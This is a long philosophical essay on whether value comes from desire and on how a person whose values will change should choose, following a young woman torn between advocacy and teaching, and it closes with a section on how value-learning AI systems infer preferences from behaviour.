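Ralph Barton Perry, a pupil of James, developed the idea in *General Theory of Value* (1926). He held that anything has value if anyone takes an interest in it, and by "interest" he meant any attitude of favour or disfavour. He ranked values by how intense an interest is, what the person prefers, and how many interests an object satisfies. The last standard, inclusiveness, has the advantage of not requiring a comparison of how strongly different people feel. If Lena can win by patient questioning, she serves both her client's interest and the witness's, which is better than serving the client's alone because a whole is greater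 than its part. But the standard gives no way to decide whether serving only the client is better than serving only the witness.

Perry therefore wanted people to bring their interests into harmony, ideally by each coming to want everyone else's fulfilment. Few people now want this, so most would have to change, which puts Perry closer to Dewey than his definition of value by interest might suggest. But advocates and witnesses could reach harmony either if advocates stopped sneering or if witnesses learned to expect nothing better. Perry can object that the second way destroys the witnesses' interest in better treatment instead of including it, but this objection doesn't apply to a witness who grew up without that interest.

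David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), came closer to Hobbes. He imagined people who each want to satisfy their own preferences as fully as possible and take no interest in how the others do. They can all gain from cooperation, and he argued that they would be rational to accept moral limits on how they pursue their gains. Gauthier counted only *considered* preferences, those that a person both acts on and professes, and that stand up to experience and reflection. He did not restrict what the preferences could be for.

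To decide how such people would share the benefits, Gauthier measured how much each of them gives up:

relative concession = (most she could claim − what she gets) / (most she could claim − what she would have without an agreement)

He thought rational bargainers would choose the outcome in which the largest relative concession is as small as possible.

They also need a reason to keep the agreement. Suppose two people who cooperate get 3 units each, someone who cheats a cooperator gets 5, and people who don't deal with each other get 1. If others detect a cheat with probability *p*, and refuse to deal with her when they do, she can expect *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 5 = 5 − 4*p*. An honest person whom everyone recognises as honest gets 3. Honest people therefore do better than cheats if *p* is greater than one half. Gauthier thought people can read one another's characters well enough for the argument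 to work.

Lena would be choosing a disposition, not just an act, so people in Gauthier's theory also decide what to become. But they decide by their existing preferences, and if Lena were a good enough actress, the same calculation would favor becoming a cheat. Gauthier also accepted that the agreement leaves out those who can offer nothing in return, including animals and some severely disabled people. James's theory handles these cases better, because even a creature with nothing to offer can make a demand.

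### Wants that people were taught

All three theories start from people's interests, which society has helped to produce. Suppose an aunt leaves £12,000 to Lena and her cousin Tom if they can agree how to divide it. If they can't, a cats' home gets everything. If Lena and Tom each want every pound, each could claim the full £12,000, and by Gauthier's formula they will settle on £6,000 each, conceding half of what they claimed.

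Now suppose that Lena has always heard that a girl who wants more than £4,000 is grasping, and that she sincerely wants no more than that. Then the most she could claim is £4,000. If she gets £3,000, her relative concession is (4 − 3)/4, or a quarter. Tom gets £9,000 and concedes (12 − 9)/12, which is also a quarter. Any other division would make one of them concede more. Lena's upbringing has cost her half her share, although nobody cheated and both are content.

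James's presumption in favour of custom has the same weakness. He thought experience had shown that the laws and customs of the land satisfy people best, but they had also trained the people whose satisfaction he was counting. He did mention the "unnamed and unnamable sorrows" that marriage brings to many people, and he thought that the people a system represses always grumble in the background. Their grumbling is a claim, and James held that there is no obligation without a claim. But a wife who has learned to blame herself for her unhappiness may make no claim at all.

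Dewey's psychology explains how this can happen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that people become emotionally attached to their habits and that prevailing ideologies present current customs as right. The encyclopedia adds that traditional morality and traditional philosophical ethics in practice served elites at most people's expense. If so, a theory that adds up the interests of people who grew up with that morality is likely to approve of it.

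This does not discredit every interest people were taught. Lena also learned her sympathy for witnesses, and her critics learned their love of equality. But if an arrangement has made people content with it, their contentment is weak evidence in its favour.

### Filtering preferences

A desire-first philosopher can accept all this without counting every preference people happen to have. He might count only those that would survive full information, including information about where they came from. Suppose Lena learns that the talk about grasping girls began with her grandfather, who wanted to keep the farm for his sons. She may be furious and decide that she wants as much as Tom does. This test uses only facts, so it brings in no moral judgments, but it may exclude too few preferences. Lena might instead decide that modesty is a virtue even though her grandfather's motives were bad, and still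 want less than Tom.

The philosopher could instead discard any preference that results from unjust treatment. That would exclude Lena's modesty, however firmly she held it. But he would first have to know which treatment was unjust, and he had hoped to derive that from people's preferences.

In his later political writings, Bernard Williams proposed a test that avoids this circle. He held that people's acceptance of a power does not help to justify it if that power produced their acceptance. A judge can ignore a witness whom the defendant has bribed without first deciding that the defendant is guilty. We can likewise ignore Lena's contentment with her family's customs without first deciding that the customs are unjust.

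The judge, though, can carry on without the bribed witness's evidence, whereas Gauthier can't divide the money without knowing what Lena wants. He has to ask what she would have wanted with a different upbringing, and there are many different upbringings. If her family had brought her up like Tom, she would have claimed £12,000. If they had sent her to a convent, she might have claimed nothing. The obvious choice is to compare her with Tom, but it is obvious because we think that girls and boys should grow up with the same expectations. That is a moral judgment, and the filter did not supply it. (Philosophers call wants that have shrunk to fit a person's circumstances adaptive preferences, and they cause trouble for theories of well-being too.)

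The American philosopher John Rawls used the most drastic filter. He noticed that an economic system shapes people's wants as well as satisfying them, so existing wants are a poor basis for judging it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* explains that, in Rawls's theory, free and equal citizens agree on terms of cooperation without knowing who they are or what they deeply care about. In that position, Lena could not ask for too little out of modesty, because she would not know that she was modest. Rawls openly made the moral assumption that citizens are free and equal. His result is more attractive than Gauthier's partly because he does not try to derive that assumption from anyone's desires.

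### Does each self have its own morality?

The self-formation view seems to make the problem worse. If people's interests determine what they ought to do, and people partly form their own interests, then perhaps Lena can choose her obligations along with her character. *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?* raises a similar worry about the idea that moral truth is whatever one would conclude on reflection. Such reflection sounds "unconstrained". If it eventually led someone to conclude that they should make as many bricks as possible, then that would be the right thing for them to do.

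James could answer that Lena's obligation comes from the witness's demand, not from her own interests. Yet he also wrote that a claim can appeal to us only if our hearts respond to it. If Lena were hardened, she would still have the obligation, but it would not move her.

Dewey thought people start out with more social interests than this picture suggests. In his chapter of Frega and Levine's book, Levine describes Dewey's example of a child who won't share a toy. The child is thinking about the toy, not about his own advantage. Adults notice the effect on other children and object, and he gradually learns to think about his own good and the other children's. Dewey therefore considered egoism and altruism to be acquired, and less basic than an interest in the welfare of the groups one belongs to. Members of a family, for example, usually think about the whole family and their place in it.

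But many groups treat outsiders badly, and some treat their own members badly too. A gangster may be devoted to his gang, and Lena's family taught her to ask for less than Tom. To address this problem, Dewey took something good that people already find in their relations with one another and extended it in imagination. The result was a democratic ideal, in which each person can develop her own abilities in ways that contribute to everyone else's good. Lena's family falls short of this ideal. But families depend on obedience as well as cooperation, and Dewey chose to extend only the cooperation. That choice was a value judgment about which social interests to build on, and it did not follow from the fact that people have such interests.

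Morality might still depend on a society's history and not on each person's choice of self. Maclure defends such a theory, in which evolution helps explain how human morality emerged and people's dealings with one another over time explain how it developed. On this theory, Lena could not change her obligations by changing herself. But a whole community might change them by changing together, and the customs that made her modest also had a long history.

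Rawls offered a different way to keep morality steady while people's aims vary. Near the end of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he argued that a person's sense of right can hold her life together, and that she doesn't need one dominant aim, such as pleasure, to do so. She can choose and revise her aims freely as long as she pursues them within limits that are fair to others. Lena the advocate and Lena the teacher would want very different things, but both would refuse to humiliate the witness.

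Michael Sandel objected in 1982 that Rawls's self is too detached from its aims and attachments to be anyone in particular. Lena, for example, does not think of being her brother's sister as something she chose. Rawls can agree about how it feels to be a sister and still insist that sisters must treat strangers fairly. But his account is limited in another way, because it describes the unity of someone who already has a sense of justice, and a ruthless advocate might unify her life just as well around winning.

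### From valuing oneself to valuing humanity

Korsgaard tried to show that even the ruthless advocate has committed herself to morality. We have seen that she thinks a person constitutes herself by acting on principle. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argued further, in roughly these steps:

1. Lena can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it, so she needs reasons.
2. She gets her reasons from descriptions under which she values herself, such as "sister" or "advocate".
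3. She could give up any one of these identities, but if she gave up all of them she would have no reason to do anything.
4. She needs some such identity because she is a human being who reflects. When she treats her identities as sources of reasons, she therefore implicitly values her own humanity.
5. Reasons are public, so if her humanity gives other people reasons, theirs gives reasons to her.

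Lena must therefore value the witness's humanity, whatever else she cares about.

The fourth step is doubtful because valuing something does not always mean valuing what makes it possible. Lena can't value anything without a working liver, but she doesn't have to see her liver as a source of reasons. Korsgaard can answer that a liver is only a cause, whereas Lena relies on her reflective nature to give her identities their authority. The fifth step is harder to defend. Korsgaard is right that when the witness asks Lena to stop, she hears a person giving a reason and not just a noise. But a chess player can also understand why her opponent wants her queen without having any reason to give it up.

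The philosopher Sharon Street agrees with Korsgaard that reasons depend on the standpoint of someone who values things. Both are constructivists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, constructivists believe there are truths about what people ought to do but deny that facts independent of this standpoint determine them. In *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, Street (2010) proposed defining the theory by this standpoint instead of by a procedure for reaching agreement. Street holds that anyone who values anything must value taking the means to her ends, but unlike Korsgaard, she thinks there is nothing in particular that everyone must care about.

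Street's test case, which she took from Allan Gibbard, is an ideally coherent Caligula. He values torturing people above everything else, has all the facts right, and never contradicts himself. Street accepts that he has most reason to torture people. She argued in 2009 that this is less shocking than it sounds, because such a creature would be far stranger than any real tyrant. The historical Caligula presumably had ordinary needs and conflicting values, and much of what he did may therefore have been a mistake by his own standards. Everyone else also has excellent reasons, from their own standpoints, to lock up the ideally coherent one.

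On Street's view, Lena should not become a Caligula, because her present values give her strong reasons not to. But if she somehow became one, she would no longer be making a mistake. Some other followers of Hume try to avoid this result by looking for reasons that apply to every social being who evaluates things. If they succeed, morality would bind every human being, though not every conceivable mind. Hopster (2017) builds on Street's theory to develop an account in which morality can be objective even though it depends on our attitudes.

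Street's theory may also give ordinary people too few reasons. If Lena's values conflict, it is unclear what, if anything, follows from them. Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, raises five objections to the theory's supposed strengths. Supporters say the theory needs no substantive moral assumptions yet allows people to be wrong about their own reasons. These strengths are hard to combine, because the fewer assumptions Street makes, the less she can say against someone whose values are coherent but horrible.

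### The realist alternative

Moral realists think that Caligula is wrong, and that neither his desires nor the self he has formed can make torture right. They also think that Lena can't make humiliation right by learning to enjoy it. The British philosopher Derek Parfit defended moral realism in *On What Matters*. According to *Does Anything Really Matter?* (2016), a collection of responses to him, he argued that there are objective truths about what we have reason to want and do, and that without them nothing would matter. For example, he thought that if an act would put someone in agony, that counts against it, whatever the agent desires.

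A realist can easily explain how people could wrong Lena by teaching her to want less than Tom. She can also say that slavery was wrong even where its victims had no hope of changing anything and had stopped asking. James can say this only if the victims still had some demand, and Gauthier can say it only if they had something to bargain with.

Realists find it harder to explain how anyone knows these truths. Evolution and upbringing have shaped our moral beliefs, and Street argues that if the moral truth is independent of all our attitudes, it would be a remarkable coincidence for those causes to have led us to it. On this view, a realist who trusts her moral beliefs is like someone who insists she has won the lottery without checking her ticket. The realist can reply that lottery tickets are equally likely to win, but Caligula's values and ours are not equally likely to be correct. Street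 will object that this reply relies on the moral beliefs in question. It does, but it is hard to see how anyone could judge the plausibility of a moral view without relying on some moral beliefs.

However this turns out, realists need a way to filter out the distortions of upbringing as much as Gauthier does. The grandfather who wanted the farm for his sons may have found it obvious that girls should ask for less. If upbringing can distort what people want, it can also distort what seems obvious to them, and someone who believes in an independent truth still has to work out which of her convictions to discard.

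Parfit's claim that nothing would otherwise matter is also too strong. The witness's distress matters to her and to anyone who cares about her, and Street can say that this is the only kind of mattering there is. It is also unclear how much realism would settle. Timothy Williamson argued in *Good as Usual* (2025) that realism about value needs little extra argument, because it follows from his general views about facts and knowledge. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) largely agrees, but points out that many realists also hoped for facts that would conclusively settle what to do. Even such facts might leave both of Lena's careers open to her.

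## Which desires show what is good for a person who will change?

Even if morality permits both of Lena's careers, she may want to know which would be better for *her*. A popular answer is that a person's good consists in satisfying her desires. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the underlying intuition that the standards for judging a life must not be alien to the aims of the person who lives it. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, adds that if Lena's good had nothing to do with her motives, it would be hard to see why she should take an interest in it.

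The difficulty is that her desires will depend on which career she takes. Suppose that after ten years she would rate the two lives out of 10 like this:

| | Rating of advocacy | Rating of teaching |
|---|---|---|
| If she becomes an advocate | 9 | 4 |
| If she becomes a teacher | 3 | 8 |

Whichever life she chooses, she will prefer it by five points, so knowing she will be glad of her choice does not help her decide.

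Later approval can even favour a plainly bad choice. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) imagines Deborah, who wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no risk. Deborah knows that if she conceives now, she will love that particular child and would not swap it for any other, yet almost everyone would tell her to wait. Pettigrew's Cheragh, by contrast, would regret either choice. Writing her novel would raise her literary standards so much that she would wish she had not written it, but if she doesn't write it, she will wish she had.

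### Is 9 more than 8?

The 9 and the 8 come from two possible people, who may not use the scale in the same way, so Lena can't conclude that she should become an advocate just because 9 is more than 8.

The usual method of measuring the strength of a desire uses gambles. We label the worst outcome the advocate can think of 0 and the best 10. If she would be equally happy with her life in court and with a gamble that gave her a 90% chance of the best outcome and a 10% chance of the worst, then she rates her life at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The same method gives the teacher's 8. But the 0 and the 10 are only labels, like the numbers for freezing and boiling on a thermometer. If we had labelled the teacher's worst outcome 2 and her best 12, her ratings would have been 10 for teaching and 5 for advocacy. These ratings would describe the same preferences, but teaching would appear better than advocacy,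 by 10 to 9.

Economists call this the problem of comparing utility (a numerical measure of how much someone values an outcome) between people. Rosati (1995) notes in *Full Information Accounts of the Good* that Allan Gibbard, following the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, thought the problem arises just as much within one person's life.

We could set everyone's worst outcome at 0 and everyone's best at 10. Pettigrew objects that a man could then improve his life by imagining worse tortures. Each would become his new 0, raising the value of things above it, such as a lemon ice cream. If Lena the advocate spends her days reading about murders, she may be able to imagine worse things than Lena the teacher can, but that hardly makes her better off.

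### Correcting desires with information

Another approach is to set aside Lena's future selves and improve the desires she has now. Few desire theorists think that satisfying just any desire benefits a person. In an example from Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and would have a miserable marriage. Idealisation replaces a person's actual desires with those she would have under better conditions, usually with more information.

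The American philosopher Richard Brandt proposed that something is good if a person would still desire it after what he called cognitive psychotherapy. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, explains that the patient uses only logic, publicly available evidence and the science of the day, and pictures the relevant facts repeatedly and vividly, without a therapist telling her what is worth wanting. Repetition matters because people can know a fact without being moved by it, as many smokers do. If Lena repeatedly pictured herself drafting contracts at eleven at night, her longing for the courtroom might fade.

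Peter Railton changed the question from what Lena would want if she were fully informed to what a fully informed Lena would want her actual self to want. The answers can differ. A Lena who knew everything about both careers would have no use for a trial week in a law office, because she would learn nothing there. But she might well want the actual Lena, who knows much less, to spend a week there.

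Both proposals deal well with mistakes, but neither obviously settles Lena's choice, because the facts she would learn include the ratings in the table. However vividly she pictured her contentment in court and in the classroom, she could still want both. Brandt's procedure removes desires that a person would lose on learning the truth. If Lena's conflicting desires all remain, it gives her no way to rank them unless she already wants one more than the other. To that extent, it assumes that the self has definite preferences once its errors are corrected.

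Velleman objects that nobody can take in a bare fact, since she has to represent it in words, figures or pictures. If one in five of Lena's clients would go to prison, she could picture a cell door closing on that client, or the other four hugging their families on the steps of the court. Both pictures are accurate, but they could affect her wish to be an advocate differently. Brandt could tell her to use both, but she would then have to decide how often to use each and in what order, and she couldn't settle that by learning more facts about prisons.

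### Can one adviser know both lives?

A fully informed adviser would also need to know what each life is like to live. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concludes that the approach is unworkable. In a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, Sobel says that people value things as they do partly because of the limitations the theory removes. Lena loves her brother partly because she grew up in one house with one set of people. Someone who knew what it was like to live in every possible family might not love any of them in that way.

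The adviser could try living the two lives one after the other. But if she taught first, she would arrive in court with a teacher's patience, so she would not learn what advocacy is like for someone who never taught. Erasing her memory between the lives would solve that problem, but when both sets of memories came back, she would remember both despising the classroom and loving it. She would need some character of her own to react to these memories, and the theory doesn't specify whose character that should be.

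Rosati develops a similar objection. Norlin (1995), in a review of her article, explains it by contrasting the choice of a way of life with the choice between licorice and peach ice cream. A person will have the same tastes afterwards whichever flavour she eats. But someone who decides whether to live in sympathy with other people or to stay stubbornly insensitive to their feelings is also deciding which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. An adviser who could appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no personality left with which to prefer one. Railton's adviser therefore needs a fixed point of view, but her knowledge seems to deprive her of one.

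Norlin thinks Rosati has shown that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. This is fair, and Lena's two lives differ less than sympathy and obtuseness do. Some barristers become teachers and can say something useful about both careers, but by then teaching will usually have changed them.

Rosati's other objection is that even an adviser who could exist may be the wrong person to consult. The adviser must empathise with people to understand how it hurts them when a friend bluntly lists their faults. If the person she is advising lacks empathy, he may not care what such a sensitive adviser wants for him. Norlin compares him to someone who hates chocolate and hears that an imaginary version of himself who loves chocolate would order the chocolate pie.

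This objection seems too strong if it means nothing can be good for a person unless she cares about it now. A boy who hates vegetables may reasonably trust an adult version of himself who likes them. But the objection has more force when the adviser's values come from a life the person has not chosen. If the adviser prefers advocacy because she has acquired an advocate's pleasure in winning, Lena can ask why that pleasure should count before she has decided to acquire it.

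According to *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Rosati also objects that these theories identify a person with her current motives, and so cannot properly answer questions about what kind of person to be. The thesis replies that a person's ideals are among her motives. This helps with someone like Pettigrew's Giang, who takes everything seriously and would like to be a little more frivolous, because his adviser can base advice on that ideal. Lena, however, admires both the fair advocate and the patient teacher, so her ideals don't settle which she should become.

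Norlin suggests defining a person's good by what she would want if she knew everything *she* was capable of knowing, a weaker standard that he thinks Rosati might accept. Lena could meet it, or come close to it, without becoming a different person. But she would be less certain about what is good for her, because the best thing about a life may be something she can't yet appreciate.

### Who chooses the procedure?

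Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, argues that we may have to decide which of such procedures to use. He criticises the view that something is valuable for a person *because* she would value it after some process of idealisation. He imagines a robot whose builders have written "maximize paperclips" into a slot in its design. Anyone can find out what the robot values by reading the slot, without any idealisation. People have no such slot, only a tangle of habits, wishes and principles. Idealisation is supposed to turn this tangle into definite values, so we can't test a procedure by checking whether it has left the person's real values unchanged.

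Suppose that a novel with no false statements or bad logic regularly turns altruistic readers into egoists. Before reading it, Lena would regard this effect as a kind of brainwashing, but afterwards she would say that the novel had opened her eyes. The requirement that an idealised Lena be fully informed seems to mean that she should read it, but it doesn't determine which of her two verdicts we should believe.

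Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing a procedure for idealising a person. First, one procedure might be best whatever the person thinks, and full information is the most plausible candidate. But the order in which she learns things may affect what she ends up valuing, and even with all the facts she would still have to settle conflicts between her wishes. Second, the right procedure could be the one she now favours. But Lena, for example, may be unsure whether she judges best when calm or when moved, and she could favour a bad procedure, such as one that protects her present opinions from every challenge. Third, the right procedure could be the one she would favour once idealised. This is circular, since we don't yet know what counts as idealising her, and a thorough brainwashing would also leave her in favour of the process that changed her.

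Carlsmith still sees some use in idealisation, since different procedures may agree about a good deal. Hardly any plausible idealised version of him, for example, would want to torture cats. Similarly, Lena's possible advisers might all warn her against becoming a bully while disagreeing about the law. Carlsmith thinks she has to decide how much to defer to each of them, and that by deciding she partly creates the standard. When a friend feared that his idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith answered that the friend could simply refuse to take such a self as his authority.

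This is persuasive when the procedures Lena trusts lead to different advice. If they all led to the same advice, her freedom to reject it would be less impressive, because she would have no trusted way of thinking left from which to reject it. Carlsmith also admits that he cannot fully explain how a choice that creates a standard can avoid being arbitrary. He observes only that the person making it is not indifferent between the options, as they would be between two identical things.

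### Wants that shrink to fit

Information may also fail to correct adaptive preferences, which the philosopher Jon Elster discussed in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The title refers to the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour.

If the city firm rejects Lena and she then decides that the law is a shallow profession, her contempt may be sour grapes. If the firm reversed its decision and her contempt disappeared within the hour, it probably came from the rejection and not from anything she had learned about the law. The experiments with art prints and holiday destinations suggest that even a free choice can have a small effect of this sort. Some of the gap between the teacher's 8 and her 3, and between the advocate's 9 and 4, may therefore be sour grapes.

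Elster did not condemn every want that adjusts to circumstances, because he distinguished changes that happen without a person noticing from changes that she plans. If Lena has decided to teach and stops reading about famous trials in order to change what she wants, her change is planned. Without this distinction, the self-formation view would have to count the fox as a success. But planning a change does not make it good for the planner. A wife might train herself to stop wanting friends because her husband disapproves of them.

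Elster's test works best when a person's earlier desire has shrunk. Lena wanted to be an advocate before the rejection, and we can compare her later feelings with that desire. This comparison relies on a self that was already fairly definite. The American philosopher Richard Arneson has raised the harder problem of desires shaped by upbringing. Lena learned as a child that girls should not want much money, and she may never have had a stronger desire for money for that lesson to reduce.

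Suppose parents could raise their daughter to want either ten difficult things, of which she would get six, or three easy things, all of which she would get. If the proportion of satisfied desires measures how well her life goes, they should teach her to want the three. If the number of satisfied desires does, they should teach her to want the ten, but they could then improve her life further by giving her a craving for buttons and plenty of buttons to satisfy it. Neither policy seems a sensible way to raise a child. Parents who care about their daughter's good ask which things are worth her wanting, and they can't answer by consulting desires she does not have yet. They are guided by their own desires for her, as a desire theorist may point out, but those desires explain what the parents do without showing that it is good for her.

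### Choosing what one cannot yet imagine

The American philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people can't make some choices by ordinary deliberation. An experience may teach a person something she could not have learned in any other way, such as what it is like to have a child. It may also change her values, and Pettigrew reports that Paul calls an experience that does this personally transformative. When an experience does both, a person can't work out beforehand how much she will value the result, because she can't imagine either the life or the person she will be when she judges it.

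Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein found the same problem in policies that steer people's choices without forcing them. One test of such a policy is whether the people it steers approve of it by their own standards. Suppose Lena's university signs every student up for a year in a law firm unless they object, and she forgets to object. By the end she may thank the university, but perhaps only because the year has given her a lawyer's values. Students sent to schools instead might have been just as grateful.

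Paul suggests that a person can choose for the sake of discovery, asking whether she wants to find out who she would become instead of trying to predict how much she would enjoy her new life. This may help someone deciding between having a child and carrying on as before. It doesn't help Lena much, because ten years in court and ten years in a classroom would each reveal a new self, and choosing either would keep her from discovering the other.

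Lena also knows something about both jobs. She has spent Thursday evenings in a school and a summer in a law office, and she can talk to people who have done each job for decades. Their reports won't tell her exactly how she would feel, but a person choosing a career seldom needs that much precision. Paul's argument is therefore stronger against precise predictions, such as the 9 and the 8, than against rough ones. Of the proposals considered here, Paul's proposal depends least on a fixed self, but it provides Lena with the least guidance.

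### Giving each self a vote

Pettigrew thinks a person making a decision such as whether to adopt a child should decide as if she were a committee of her past, present and future selves. She would value each option by taking a weighted average of the ratings it would get from the selves who would exist if she chose it.

In his main example, Aneri is choosing between the police and a job in conservation. She now rates the police at 3 and conservation at 5. Working in conservation would not change her values, but in the police she would come to value conformity more and would rate her job at 10. If we ignore her past selves and give her present self weight *w*, her future self has weight 1 − *w*. The police then score 3*w* + 10(1 − *w*), while conservation scores 5 whatever the weights, so she should join the police if *w* is less than 5/7.

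Now suppose that Lena at present rates advocacy at 5 and teaching at 6. Her two options score as follows:

- Advocacy: 5*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 4*w*
- Teaching: 6*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − 2*w*

Advocacy scores higher if *w* is less than one half, and teaching scores higher if it is more. The advocate's rating of 4 for teaching and the teacher's rating of 3 for advocacy don't count, because if Lena teaches, she never becomes the advocate who would have looked down on teaching.

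If Lena is undecided and rates both careers at 6, her present desires add the same amount to each. Advocacy then scores higher if her future desires get any weight at all, and the only reason is that 9 is more than 8. So the result depends entirely on the common scale in just the cases where her present desires don't favor either career.

Pettigrew proposes finding that scale by comparing differences between desires, which he thinks people can do even though he doubts they can tell a desire's absolute strength by introspection. Suppose Lena now rates teaching in a well-run school at 6 and teaching in a badly run one at 4. Lena the teacher might later judge that her regard for the well-run school had grown by as much as the earlier gap between the two schools. That gap was 2, so her new rating on the old scale is 6 + 2 = 8. A second comparison would fix the rest of her scale. The advocate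 could do the same, which would put both sets of ratings on the present Lena's scale.

This ingenious method makes the comparison between 9 and 8 meaningful if the judgments are accurate. But the teacher has to remember how large the gap between the schools used to seem, and years of teaching may have changed her memory as well as her tastes. Lena also needs the answer now, before either later self exists. She could ask older teachers and advocates how their feelings changed, though their feelings were different from hers to begin with.

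Pettigrew shows that the method's verdict can change when the same options are described in more detail. He therefore also requires people to describe each outcome in enough detail to include everything that any of their past, present or future selves cares about. Lena can't do this if she will come to care about things she has not yet noticed. So Pettigrew assumes that each of her possible selves has definite values and that she can find out what they are, even though he does not assume that she has one fixed self.

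Lena must also decide how much weight to give each future self. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, held that personal identity consists in psychological and physical continuity, which comes in degrees, so a later self with few connections to the present one may count almost as a different person. Lena might therefore give less weight to the self who would have less in common with her. If she stays at home, she will keep more of her attachments, so the teacher she would become there would probably get more weight. But someone who wants to leave a narrow life behind could reasonably think that a self who resembles her less deserves more weight.

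No member of the committee is neutral about how to weigh the present against the future. Given the ratings above, Lena the teacher would approve of having given most of the weight to the present, while Lena the advocate would approve of having given most of it to the future.

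## Whose values should a value-learning system take as its basis?

Suppose Lena hands some of this weighing over to an AI system that books her trains, reminds her of deadlines, drafts her job applications and advises her which ones to send. Its designers built it as a value-learning system, which infers what people value from their behaviour or statements and acts on the result. They had to decide what would count as helping her, and so which of her possible selves the system should serve.

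### From choices to a reward function

Most value-learning systems represent what a person wants as a reward function, which gives a numerical score to each thing she might do or bring about. The value of an action is the total reward she can expect if she takes it. In inverse reinforcement learning, a method dating from about 2000, a system infers a reward function that would explain a person's behaviour.

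To do this, the system needs an assumption about how people's wants lead to their actions. Nobody always takes the best option, so researchers usually assume that people take better options more often than worse ones:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × V(a))

Here *a* is one of the actions open to the person, P(a) is the probability that she takes it, and V(a) is its value to her. exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the probability of each action is its exp(β × V(a)) divided by the sum of these terms for all her actions. β measures how reliably she picks the better action. If β is 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best.

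Suppose a Thursday evening at the school is worth 2 units to Lena, an evening at home is worth 1, and β is 1. Then exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(1) is 2.72, so the probability that she goes to the school is 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. A system can run this calculation in reverse to infer her values from her choices. It might compare two hypotheses: that the school is worth one unit more to her than home, and that it is worth one unit less. The probability that she goes three Thursdays in a row is 0.73³, or 39%, on the first hypothesis and 0.27³, or 2%, on the second. If the system initially gave the two hypotheses equal probability, then after she went three times it would give a probability of about 95% that she prefers the school.

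Chatbot developers have used much the same model in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People say which of two answers is better, and the system infers a reward function from their comparisons.

The model treats mistakes as random, but they often aren't. If Lena means to study every evening but always watches another episode of a serial instead, the system will infer that she prefers the serial. Adding up rewards moment by moment also makes some desires hard to express. Lena may want to go to her brother's birthday because she promised to last spring, but the system can give that promise weight only if its description of the present situation includes it.

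### Why behaviour does not identify values

Lena's three Thursdays also fit the much stranger hypothesis that she prefers staying at home by one unit but tends to do the opposite of what she wants (β = −1). The probability that she goes to the school is still 73%, because the two minus signs cancel.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how general this problem is. They imagined an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation, which they call her policy. To learn what she wants, the observer has to separate her reward function from her "planner", the process, biases included, that turns her wants into actions. But every possible reward function is compatible with her policy, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, since a planner can ignore the reward function and produce exactly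 what she does.

One would expect to exclude such explanations because they are contrived. Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, and one can measure the simplicity of a theory by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that this makes things worse, because the following explanations of Lena are all very simple:

- She wants nothing, and acts as she does anyway.
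- She wants, at every moment, to do exactly what she is doing, and is perfectly rational.
- She wants, at every moment, to avoid doing exactly what she is doing, and is perfectly irrational.

Each of these explanations is hardly longer than Lena's policy itself. A realistic explanation must also include which biases she has and how strong they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate account of a person's planner would have to include many such details. Even if an observer found the realistic explanation, he could reverse both the wants and the planner and get another explanation that is about as simple. So he can't use simplicity to determine whether Lena wants to help her brother or harm him.

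The argument about reversal is close to a proof, provided the programming language is reasonable. The claim that a realistic explanation must be more complex than the absurd ones is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann supported with informal arguments. Asking Lena what she wants doesn't avoid the problem either, because her answer is also behaviour, and a system has to assume that she is sincere and knows what she wants.

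They concluded that a system needs what they called normative assumptions, which it can't learn from observation alone. They compared this to Hume's point that one can't derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is loose, because what Lena wants is itself a fact about her. But it partly holds, because anyone who calls the extra episode a lapse rather than her real preference is applying a standard of good reasoning that doesn't come from her behaviour.

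In practice, the problem is less serious than it sounds, because people make such assumptions about each other all the time and often agree. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. Under this assumption, people can make mistakes but are very unlikely to systematically defeat their own purposes. Knowing something about a person's beliefs and tastes also helps. If Ben picks up a can of anchovies, he may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. A system that has already learned that he hates anchovies can infer that he probably misread the label.

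### When there is nothing settled to identify

Ben's case comes from *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025), but de Font-Reaulx is more concerned with values that people never show in their behaviour. For example, he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never had to run away from one. He thinks a system could infer such values from others it already knows, because people want many things for the sake of something else. Suppose that catching flu has a value of −10 units for Miriam, and that a vaccination would lower her risk from 20% to 5%. Even if she doesn't care about the injection itself, vaccination is worth 10 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 1.5 units to her. A system that knew how much she dreads flu could work this out before she had ever encountered a vaccine.

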